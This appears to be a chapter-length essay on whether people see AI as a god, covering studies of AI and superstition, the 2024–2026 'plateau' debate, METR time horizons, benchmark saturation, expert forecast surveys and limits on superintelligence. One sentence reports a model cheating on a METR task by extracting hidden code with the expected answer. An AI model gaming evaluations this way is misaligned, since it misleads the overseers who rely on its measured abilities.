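Primes about machines sped up responses to the religious words by exactly as much as primes about gods did. The result is striking for such a simple test but needs repeating with more people. Spatola and Urbanska mistakenly report a probability of 0.044 that chance alone would produce an effect as large as their main one, when their test statistic implies about 0.004. The corrected value would strengthen their case, but the error makes their other figures harder to trust. The primes also lasted a quarter of a second, which is long enough to read a word, so the participants may have been aware of the connection.

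Spatola and Urbanska suggest a less religious explanation. People may sort things into those like themselves and those unlike themselves, and group gods with machines only because neither is human or animal. Testing this would require primes about other powerful things that aren't living creatures, such as governments or storms. Both studies took place before ChatGPT, when few people had much experience of AI. The researchers expected the association to weaken as people learned more about the machines.

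In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024), Lee and colleagues gave 238 people made-up predictions about their behaviour, said to come from AI, astrology or a personality test, and asked how believable each one was. People who believed the astrological predictions also tended to believe the AI ones. With the other factors in the analysis held constant, each extra point in the rating for astrology went with an extra 0.31 points for AI, and each extra point for the personality test went with an extra 0.46. Lee and colleagues found no evidence that people who think more analytically were less likely to believe the predictions.

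The thesis version of this study, *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), uses "rational superstition" to mean trusting AI because it seems scientific. The results fit that description, but some people rate almost everything highly, which would also make all three sets of answers rise together. The link with personality tests was also stronger than the one with astrology, and people don't generally consider personality tests divine. At most, the study suggests that some people treat AI as an oracle and trust its answers without checking them.

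*From tools to thieves* (2025) has the largest collection of ordinary people's comparisons for AI. Myra Cheng and colleagues asked a nationally representative sample of Americans for a metaphor for AI, gathered more than 12,000 answers over a year, and identified 20 dominant metaphors. Their main results concern how human, warm and competent AI seemed to people. Human-likeness scores rose 34% over the year, and warmth scores rose 41%. These scores don't show how many people were thinking of a god, and they would rise just as much if people were coming to see AI as a friendly assistant.

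Singler counted explicitly religious language and found very little. She searched Twitter for the phrase "blessed by the algorithm", which people use when a website promotes their video or an app sends them a good job. Between September 2014 and October 2019 she found 181 posts, or about three a month, when Twitter users were posting hundreds of millions of messages a day. Posts peaked in March 2018, after a Twitter executive repeated the phrase, which he had heard from a Lyft driver. The opposite phrase, "cursed by the algorithm", appeared in seven posts.

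Most of these posts used the phrase to mean good luck. In Singler's categorization by subject, only 26 of the 181 posts (14%) contained a further religious element, such as an altar or a prayer. Many of the writers were joking. Some referred to "algorithm gods" in the plural, perhaps because each website has its own algorithm. Many minor gods who hand out views and taxi fares are very different from a single all-powerful machine.

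Singler thinks the jokes still matter, because repeated talk about AI gods can make a new religion seem more established. Her main example is the Turing Church, a transhumanist movement whose co-founder, Giulio Prisco, hopes that people will find gods among the stars, build gods and become gods themselves. Her search covered one exact phrase and would have missed anyone who called AI a god in other words, so it can't show what percentage of the public does so. It does suggest that ordinary people rarely talked this way, and that when they did, they usually meant the software that chose their videos or their next job.

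## 2024 to 2026: talk of a plateau and measured gains

While some people were describing AI as a god, others thought it had almost stopped improving. They said so most often in November 2024 and August 2025, but measured progress continued through both periods and was probably speeding up.

### From Orion to GPT-5

On 9 November 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a smaller advance on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3. Bloomberg soon reported similar difficulties at Google and Anthropic. Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to found his own company, told Reuters that the 2010s had been "the age of scaling" and that researchers were now back in an age of discovery. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, said the reports confirmed his warnings of diminishing returns. Altman replied on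 X that "there is no wall".

The reports were right about Orion, which OpenAI released in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. Many reviewers thought the improvement modest for such an expensive model. But OpenAI had already found another way to make progress. In September 2024 it had released a preview of o1, a reasoning model, which writes out a long series of steps before it answers. OpenAI trained o1 by reinforcement learning, which works best on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and coding. These checks provided the source of truth that ChatGPT's training had lacked.

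The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025. A week later, shares in the chip designer Nvidia fell 17% in a day, a loss of nearly $600 billion. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". A reported training cost of $5.6 million alarmed investors, though that figure covered only the final training run of the model DeepSeek had built R1 on. On standard benchmarks, R1 roughly matched the full version of o1, which OpenAI had released the month before. Unlike o1, R1 was free, so it was the first reasoning model many people had used, and the public was reacting partly to this access, as it had with ChatGPT.

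OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and Altman compared using it to talking with an expert who had a PhD in any subject. Users quickly posted its mistakes with maps and spelling. OpenAI had also withdrawn GPT-4o, an older model that many people liked for its warmth, and protests made it restore GPT-4o for paying customers within days. A fault in the software that chose between a fast model and a reasoning one made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" on its first day, Altman admitted. Marcus called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". The New Yorker published an essay by the computer scientist Cal Newport headed *What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*

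Talk of a financial bubble followed. Altman told reporters that month that investors were overexcited about AI, and a widely quoted report from an MIT project claimed that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. In October the Bank of England warned that share prices could fall sharply. The warnings about shares might have been right, but they were separate from the question of how fast AI was improving. The internet, for example, kept growing after internet companies' shares collapsed in 2000.

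### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had a measurement of GPT-5 ready on the day the model was released. It had introduced its method earlier that year in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The method measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A task's length is the time a skilled human needs to complete it.

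To estimate it, METR first pays experienced programmers and other specialists to do the tasks, and takes an average of their times. An AI system then attempts each task about six times. METR fits a curve to the results, much like the Elo curve in chess, in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for a task, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours, and the AI system usually finishes them much sooner.

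The table gives values that METR (2026) published in January 2026 for a larger set of 228 tasks, followed by its later result for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

| Model | Date | Horizon at 50% success | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Released February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | Released April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes |
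| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Released November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours | Too long to measure reliably |

The horizon doubled almost six times in the 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5. METR had originally found a doubling about every seven months since 2019. With the new tasks, it found a doubling every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024, but cautioned that the trend depends somewhat on the choice of tasks. In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated some recent values by up to a fifth.

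METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that time-horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, because the set of tasks has too few that the best models fail. In the January set, people had done only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and METR estimated the times for the rest. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR scored the model's cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer.

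METR's figures showed no sign of a slowdown with GPT-5, despite its disappointing launch. METR's first value for the model was 2 hours 17 minutes, up from 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, according to *tdko's Shortform* (2025), posted on the forum LessWrong. The two models came out 113 days apart, which implies a doubling every 197 days, almost exactly METR's long-term average of 196. The match is partly luck, given the width of the intervals.

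Some forum members nevertheless thought GPT-5's result counted against the fastest forecasts. Its horizon at 80% success was 25 minutes, while the well-known scenario *AI 2027* projected four hours by the end of 2025. One commenter could not see how any model would reach eight times GPT-5's figure that year. None did, but Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026, according to the technology writer Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

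Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that by February 2026 the chart was provoking "excitement and unease". It also made the common mistake of telling listeners that AI was getting "twice as good" about every seven months. With GPT-5's first published values (*k* of about 0.8), doubling the horizon raises the chance of success on a two-hour task from roughly half to two-thirds. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called the measure "many people's first introduction" to the case that AI will matter greatly. Many people may therefore have started with an exaggerated idea of what the measure shows.

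### Epoch's index and two exhausted benchmarks

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines scores from many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. It fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. The top score was about 126 in March 2023 (GPT-4), 142 in December 2024 (o1), 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) and 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra). The top score therefore rose by about 9 points a year over the first interval, 12 over the second and 16 over the third.

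The index can show whether scores are rising faster than before, but not whether AI became 10% or ten times more capable, because a point has no meaning outside the scale. Epoch AI examined its index and three other measures and found a clear acceleration that seemed to coincide with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. It added that progress may have sped up less on work whose answers are hard to check. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian account of OpenAI's November 2026 figures, gives 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's own version of the index, compared with Epoch's figure of 14 since late 2024.

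Two benchmarks designed to be difficult stayed difficult for only months. One was FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch. The best score was about 5% at its launch in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems. Epoch had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Faulty problems can lower scores, so the two percentages are not exactly comparable, but the errors could explain only part of the rise.

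ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, puts AI systems into small puzzle worlds without instructions. People can solve all of them. The best model scored about 0.5% when the benchmark came out in March 2026, and less than six months later GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* explains that the famous 99.9% figure came from a run with software features designed by OpenAI. ARC Prize said that mastering the benchmark does not prove a system is AGI, because closed puzzles are much simpler than the real world.

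The newest evidence comes from METR researchers who spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in autumn 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives their main estimate, that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They thought the factor could be from 1.3 to 3, and attributed most of the speedup to AI's help with the research. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence.

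Outsiders can't check the result because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the material could speed up competitors. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), the report alarmed many people who worry about AI takeover, but even Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who shares that worry, called for much more concrete evidence.

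### Why many users saw little change

Most people use chatbots for tasks that chatbots already did well. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) found that only about 4% of messages concerned programming, while nearly 80% asked for practical advice, information or help with writing. METR's curve suggests that a better model would change the results of such short requests very little. With METR's first values for GPT-5, the curve predicts a 99% success rate on tasks that take a person half a minute. Doubling the horizon would reduce failures from one in 100 to about one in 175, which few users would notice. METR's tasks are mostly programming, so this is only an illustration, but the same should hold wherever a model already succeeds nearly every time.

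Many users had also never tried the models that improved most. A few days after GPT-5's launch, Altman said that the share of free users using a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%.

Experienced users found much the same in November 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic's new top model, Claude Fable 5.2, won't be noticeably better than the cheaper Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but is the better choice for long or difficult tasks. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that it is already not worth paying for on many tasks.

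Companies also divided their progress into smaller steps. GPT-5's time horizon was about 60 times GPT-4's, but less than twice that of o3, which had come out four months earlier. GPT-6.2 Astra followed GPT-6 Astra by eleven weeks, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that it scored 5.2 points higher on a test of professional work, at under a third of the cost. Some steps were larger. Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on one coding benchmark, compared with 56.3% for the previous version, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Frequent releases also don't always prevent surprise, since GPT-4 caused a sensation less than four months after ChatGPT came out.

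The evidence that familiarity dulled surprise is weaker. The AI effect would predict this, and Americans' ratings of AI barely rose after 2023. But in Quinnipiac's March 2026 survey, half of American adults said AI was developing faster than they had expected, so many people could still be surprised. To find out, researchers would need to follow the same users through several releases, which nobody seems to have done.

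Some complaints about new models were correct. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz reports mostly negative feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra despite its high benchmark scores. The model could solve extremely hard problems but often misunderstood what the user wanted. Users who thought it a step backward had noticed this weakness, which the benchmarks missed. Altman admitted that OpenAI had to make its models nicer to work with.

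Outsiders also see only what companies release. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that its pace had not changed apart from one jump at Mythos. That argument fails once METR's data on unreleased models are included.

### Benchmarks and real work

A 50% success rate is a low standard for most jobs. Someone who has to check every answer and redo half of them may save no time. In the first estimates for GPT-5, the time horizon falls from 137 minutes at 50% success to 25 minutes at 80% and about 9 minutes at 90%. METR's tasks are also neater than ordinary work, because each has clear instructions and a result that software can score. The people METR timed were new to the task, like freelance contractors, and an employee who knew the project would often be much faster.

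Naam compares the benchmark with records of actual work at AI companies. He finds that AI systems succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusted OpenAI's figure for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates from benchmark scores were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He argues that this gap is growing.

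Part of the gap comes from who was timed. Naam notes that an expert may need only a tenth of the time that METR's programmers took. If the full tenfold difference applied, OpenAI's gap would shrink from 33-fold to about threefold, which is less than two doublings.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) gives success rates for research tasks that its coding agents attempted alone. The horizons in the bottom rows come from fitting a curve like METR's to the two rates for each month.

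| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied horizon at 50% success | 51 minutes | 133 minutes |
| Implied horizon at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

These horizons are rough, especially at 80%, because each month has only two data points. But they suggest how METR's chart and Naam's objection could both be right. The agents became much better at long tasks, at a rate equal to a doubling every five months, while the length of task they could do reliably hardly changed. OpenAI's staff may also have begun to hand over harder work, which would hide some improvement. Even so, the October figure at 50% is close to METR's first value for GPT-5, from 14 months earlier.

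AI models also fall short in tests of office work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models some of Epoch's regular jobs, such as graphic design and planning research. The best two met 65% of the marking criteria on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published the following month, Hong (2026) reported that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of employees, although two of them led Epoch's own Capabilities Index.

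METR has begun to test judgement too. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's update of 20 November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that one task was to design a new evaluation of AI, and that METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. The ratings had still risen in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above" it.

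Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, reached a similar view by using Fable 5.2. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI and says its weaknesses have become harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors.

### AI as normal technology

In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania observes that people who consider AI a normal technology look at market indicators, while those who expect it to transform or destroy the world listen to the industry. The term "normal technology" comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. By "normal" they mean that people can keep control of AI and that it will change the economy over decades. They don't mean that it is unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too.

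Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products, and the slower process of people and organisations adopting them. Electric motors brought factories only small gains at first, because owners put them in buildings designed around a central steam engine. The large gains came decades later, after owners had changed the factories' layout and how people worked in them. Hospitals, courts and banks have further reason to delay because mistakes there can do serious harm and regulators require evidence of safety. On this view, a benchmark score can rise quickly without much effect on output.

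Data on output and employment fit this fairly well. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI tools raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no widespread loss of jobs in America, though employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In a METR experiment in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them 20% faster. METR's follow-up a year later suggested that AI did speed programmers up, but many refused to work without it, which made the comparison unreliable.

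METR's and Epoch's trends are therefore compatible with slow adoption but not with a plateau in ability, which Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't require. The real disagreement is over whether AI can speed up its own development, because an AI company can use its own tools without waiting for hospitals or regulators. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI tools a day in October 2026, 62% more than in September. But the agents' success rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models, so even with adoption this fast, people still have to do much of the work.

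## What experts forecast, and how it differs from the image of a god

For more than fifty years, researchers have answered surveys about when machines will match people. The dates they predict have moved much closer since 2022, though rewording the question can still shift them by decades. Together with technical work on the limits of intelligence, these surveys let us check the image of superintelligence as a god one attribute at a time.

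### The record of forecasts

In 1972 Donald Michie, a researcher at Edinburgh, polled 67 British and American computer scientists. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reprint his results beside those of their own survey from 2012 and 2013. They sent their survey to people who had attended conferences on AGI or the philosophy of AI, members of a Greek AI association, and the hundred most-cited authors in the field.

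AI Impacts, a research group in California, has since surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences four times. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the 2016 survey, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compares the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The group ran the fourth in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account in Portfolio.

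The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting world events. Metaculus is a website where anyone can post a forecast. The AI Futures Project produced the scenario *AI 2027*, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the view of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on an October 2026 poll of researchers by the publication Cybernews.

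| Date | Respondents | What they had to put a date on | Median, or year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 67 computer scientists (Michie) | "computing exhibiting intelligence at adult human level" | Unknown |
| 2012–13 | 170 people in four groups | Machines that "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human" | 2040 |
| 2016 | 352 conference authors | "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" | 2061 |
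| 2022 | 738 conference authors | The same | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 conference authors | The same | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 conference authors | The same | 2042 |
| By 2026 | Eli Lifland, AI Futures Project | AGI | About 2031 |
| April–May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI better than a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |
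| April–May 2026 | Superforecasters | The same | 2047, if it arrives before 2100 |
| July 2026 | About 1,800 Metaculus forecasters | "Weakly general AI", which must pass several set tests | August 2028 |
| July 2026 | About 1,900 Metaculus forecasters | "First general AI system", which must also assemble a model car | October 2032 |
| October 2026 | 103 researchers (Cybernews) | AI that does a wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a well-trained person | 3–5 years away |

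Michie's percentages, as Müller and Bostrom print them, add up to only 62%, so nobody can calculate a median from them. But only 1% of his respondents chose ten years or less, which is much more cautious than the "15 years" Darrach had heard from researchers two years before.

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100. Their median date of 2050 assumes this will happen, so it is earlier than their overall median. The overall chance reaches 50% only when the chance under that assumption reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), which is some time after 2050.

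In the AI Impacts surveys, the forecast date has moved 19 years earlier in eight years, so the expected wait has shrunk from 45 years to 18. Müller and Bostrom mention the old complaint that AI is always forecast to arrive "in 25 years or so". If that were still true, the forecast date would have moved one year later every year.

Most of that change came between the 2022 survey, just before ChatGPT's release, and the 2023 survey. The forecast date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier. But AI Impacts also asked about 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, and their dates moved only one year earlier on average, with eleven moving later. Near dates have less room to move than distant ones, but this still looks more like a change of mood about AI in general than a reassessment of what it could do next. Researchers may have been reacting to ChatGPT much as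 the public did.

### How wording moves the dates

In 2023 AI Impacts also asked some of its respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their answers gave a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years later than the 2047 date for every task. In the 2024 survey the dates were 2098 for every occupation and 2042 for every task, a gap of 56 years.

An occupation is made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation. The forecast dates for all tasks and all occupations should therefore be close. Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the dates are far apart. Before the question about all occupations, they had asked about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then asked for a job that would be among the last to go. Respondents most often suggested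 jobs in computing and mathematics, their own field. Thinking about particular people at work may have made automating every occupation seem harder. Some respondents may also have forecast when employers would actually replace everyone, despite instructions to ignore that.

A second wording effect comes from how the question asks about uncertainty. AI Impacts asked half its respondents for the years by which machines would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of outperforming people at every task, and the other half for the chance of this happening within 10, 20 and 50 years. Both questions describe the same probability curve, but in 2023 the first group's combined forecast reached 50% after 17 years and the second's after 34. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged all the curves, giving the two wordings equal weight. The published date of 2047 therefore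 falls between the two groups' forecasts of roughly 2040 and 2057.

The forecast also depends on which average is used. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median year was 2040 but the mean was 2081, because respondents could choose any year up to 5000 and a few very late answers pulled the mean upward. Surveys also differ in how difficult a milestone they define. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey about machines that do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This definition leaves out the hardest tenth of tasks, which could easily take the longest.

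Readers can also misunderstand what a percentage measures. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of panellists would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, and the average answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as the probability of rapid progress, then changed the wording after critics complained, according to a discussion under *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. Suppose every expert were certain that AI in 2030 would be a borderline case that 23% of the panel would call rapid. The average answer would be 23%, even though every expert saw no chance of a majority calling it rapid.

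### Who answers, and how accurate they have been

*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) notes that of the 170 people in Müller and Bostrom's survey, 72 had attended the AGI conferences and only 29 were among the most-cited authors. The AGI group had the highest response rate (65%, against 10% for the Greek association) and gave a median forecast of 2040, ten years earlier than the most-cited authors. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and well-known critic of AI, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who hadn't replied and got three more answers, too few to show whether the majority who didn't reply disagreed with those who did.

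AI Impacts' surveys had response rates of 21% in 2016, 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. A reader of Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, objected that researchers who are unconcerned about AI's dangers may not have opened the survey. AI Impacts answers in its *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, that it paid people to take part, and that about 95% of those who answered one question reached the end. Respondents who had given little thought to smarter-than-human machines also gave a median 5% chance of human extinction or a similar loss of power, the same as everyone else.

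This defends the figure for risk well but helps less with the dates. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely than others to respond and expected machines to outperform people 11 years sooner, so a fuller sample might give an earlier date. The 2024 sample probably also had too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its names.

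Nobody can yet check a forecast for the 2040s. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a 10% chance of human-level machines by 2022, so the absence of such machines is consistent with their forecast. Forecasts about particular tasks can be checked sooner. In 2023, researchers expected it to take 17 years before AI could wire a new house and 27 before it could solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem.

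Forecasts for a single year are easier to score. Epoch AI compared predictions about AI in 2025 from people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those from people who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. Someone who is good at predicting next year's benchmark scores may therefore be no better than others at judging whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

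Grace and colleagues concede that specialists often forecast poorly and that the wording effects count against the accuracy of their results. On many questions the answers were so far apart that most of them had to be wrong. The average of many poor guesses can be good, but only when their errors cancel out, and researchers who read the same news may all be wrong in the same way.

### What the public expects

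In the Sentience Institute's AIMS survey, Anthis and colleagues got a five-year forecast for sentient AI from American adults. That forecast can't be compared with the dates in the table, which concern ability rather than sentience. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* gives a fairer comparison, because non-experts and AI researchers both answered Müller and Bostrom's question. The median answer was about 2039 among non-experts and about 2061 among AI researchers.

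On more concrete questions, the public usually expects less progress than experts do. Portfolio reports that this was true of 71% of the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasts. For example, the expert panel thought generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the median member of the public said 10%. The experts expected much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies did.

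These results are consistent if people judge "human-level" AI by how it talks and working hours by what they see at their own jobs. A chatbot that converses fluently already seems close to human, but their workplaces have hardly changed. No one seems to have tested this explanation, and the surveys are from different years.

### All-knowing: the problem of chaos

Heninger and Johnson (2023) begin *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* with an intelligence that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined in 1814. It would know every force in nature and the position of everything in it. For this intelligence "nothing would be uncertain", and it would see the future as clearly as the past. But many systems are chaotic, which means that small errors in what one knows about them grow exponentially.

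The weather is the standard example. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) puts the time that errors in AI weather forecasts take to double at about 1.5 to 2.3 days. Assume two days. An initial error of *e* then becomes *e* × 2^(*t*/2) after *t* days, and a forecast stops being useful when this reaches some limit *L*:

useful days = 2 × log₂(*L*/*e*)

Making the measurements a thousand times more accurate divides *e* by 1,000, which extends the forecast by 2 × log₂(1,000), or about 20 days. Making them a million times more accurate extends it by about 40 days. A machine whose measurements were more accurate than ours by Levandowski's factor of a billion would gain about two months and still couldn't predict whether it will rain on a particular day next year.

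Even this may be too generous, because errors in small features of the weather grow faster than errors in large ones. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz modelled how an error about a small eddy spreads to eddies twice as wide, then twice as wide again. In the usual theory of turbulence, halving an eddy's width cuts the time the error takes to spread to the next size to 63%. The total time is then proportional to 1 + 0.63 + 0.63² and so on, which never exceeds 2.7 however small the first eddy. On this theory, forecasts have a limit of about two weeks that better instruments cannot extend.

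Some meteorologists think the limit is further away, and AI has given them new evidence. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions of GraphCast, an AI weather model, until its forecast matched what had happened. The adjusted forecasts cut the error at ten days by 86% and kept some skill for 33 days. But the same starting conditions improved a different model's forecasts by at most 21%, so much of the adjustment was probably compensating for GraphCast's own errors. The method also requires knowing the outcome in advance. It shows that GraphCast can forecast a month ahead from the right starting conditions, but not how anyone could find those conditions in time.

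Better software does not remove the limit on how far ahead weather can be forecast. *Predictability of Global AI Weather Models* (2024) describes a dilemma: a good AI model has to reproduce the chaos of the atmosphere, but that chaos prevents it from forecasting far ahead.

In other systems, physics limits prediction much sooner. AI Impacts' *You can't predict a game of pinball* calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. Twelve bounces multiply the error by 5¹², or about 244 million, so an initial error the width of an atom, about a ten-billionth of a metre, becomes 2.4 centimetres, roughly the size of the disks. Nobody can launch a pinball more precisely than to within an atom's width, so no intelligence could predict the thirteenth bounce.

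A superintelligence could still know a great deal about chaotic systems, such as how often it rains in March, even if it couldn't predict which days. Heninger and Johnson think that chaos in the brain probably makes some human behaviour unpredictable too, which would make people harder to manipulate, though they present this as an open question. Chaos doesn't limit the knowledge of the God of classical theism, since he doesn't need to measure the world to know it.

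### All-powerful: what limits the returns to intelligence

In "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei described limits that could slow or stop even a very intelligent system. Experiments on cells and animals take time because they grow at their own speed. Some questions lack data, as in particle physics, where clever theorists can do little until someone builds a bigger accelerator. Physical laws make some things impossible, such as travelling faster than light. People and institutions also cause delay through clinical trials, regulations and reluctance to change habits. Amodei also listed chaos as a limit. He runs a company that sells AI, so he had no commercial reason to invent these limits.

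A simple formula, which engineers use for computers that can speed up only part of a job, gives an idea of their importance. If *w* is the share of a project's time that goes on waiting, and a machine does the rest *s* times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*)

Suppose that growing cells and running trials takes 30% of the time needed to develop a drug. If a machine did the other 70% a hundred times faster, the whole project would go about 3.3 times faster, and the result would be about the same if the machine did it a million times faster.

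Amodei nevertheless predicts that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, a tenfold speed-up. By this formula, waiting would have to take up less than a tenth of the time now, or AI would have to shorten the waiting too. Amodei expects AI to shorten it. He thinks AI will at first depend heavily on slow experiments and institutions, then find ways around many of them, for instance by designing better laboratory methods, though never around the laws of physics. That is plausible for laboratory work, but less so for a trial that measures five-year survival.

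On this account a superintelligence has great power, but it acquires that power slowly and with people's cooperation. Unlike the God of Genesis, who creates light by commanding it, Amodei's geniuses would have to get approval for some of what they do, such as planning permission for new buildings.

### Goodness and mystery

Researchers don't assume that advanced AI will be good. They estimate the chance that it will do harm, which believers in a perfectly good God don't usually do for him. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the average respondent gave a 52% chance that human-level machines would have a good or extremely good effect, and a 31% chance that the effect would be bad or extremely bad. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance of something as bad as human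 extinction. The median researcher in 2024 gave a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly lasting loss of human power.

Surveys give more support to the idea that people won't understand AI. Only 20% of researchers surveyed in 2023 thought it more likely than not that users in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for an AI system's choices. Unlike God's mystery, this kind doesn't require superior intelligence. Engineers already struggle to explain models much less intelligent than they are, because the models consist of billions of numbers that no person chose.

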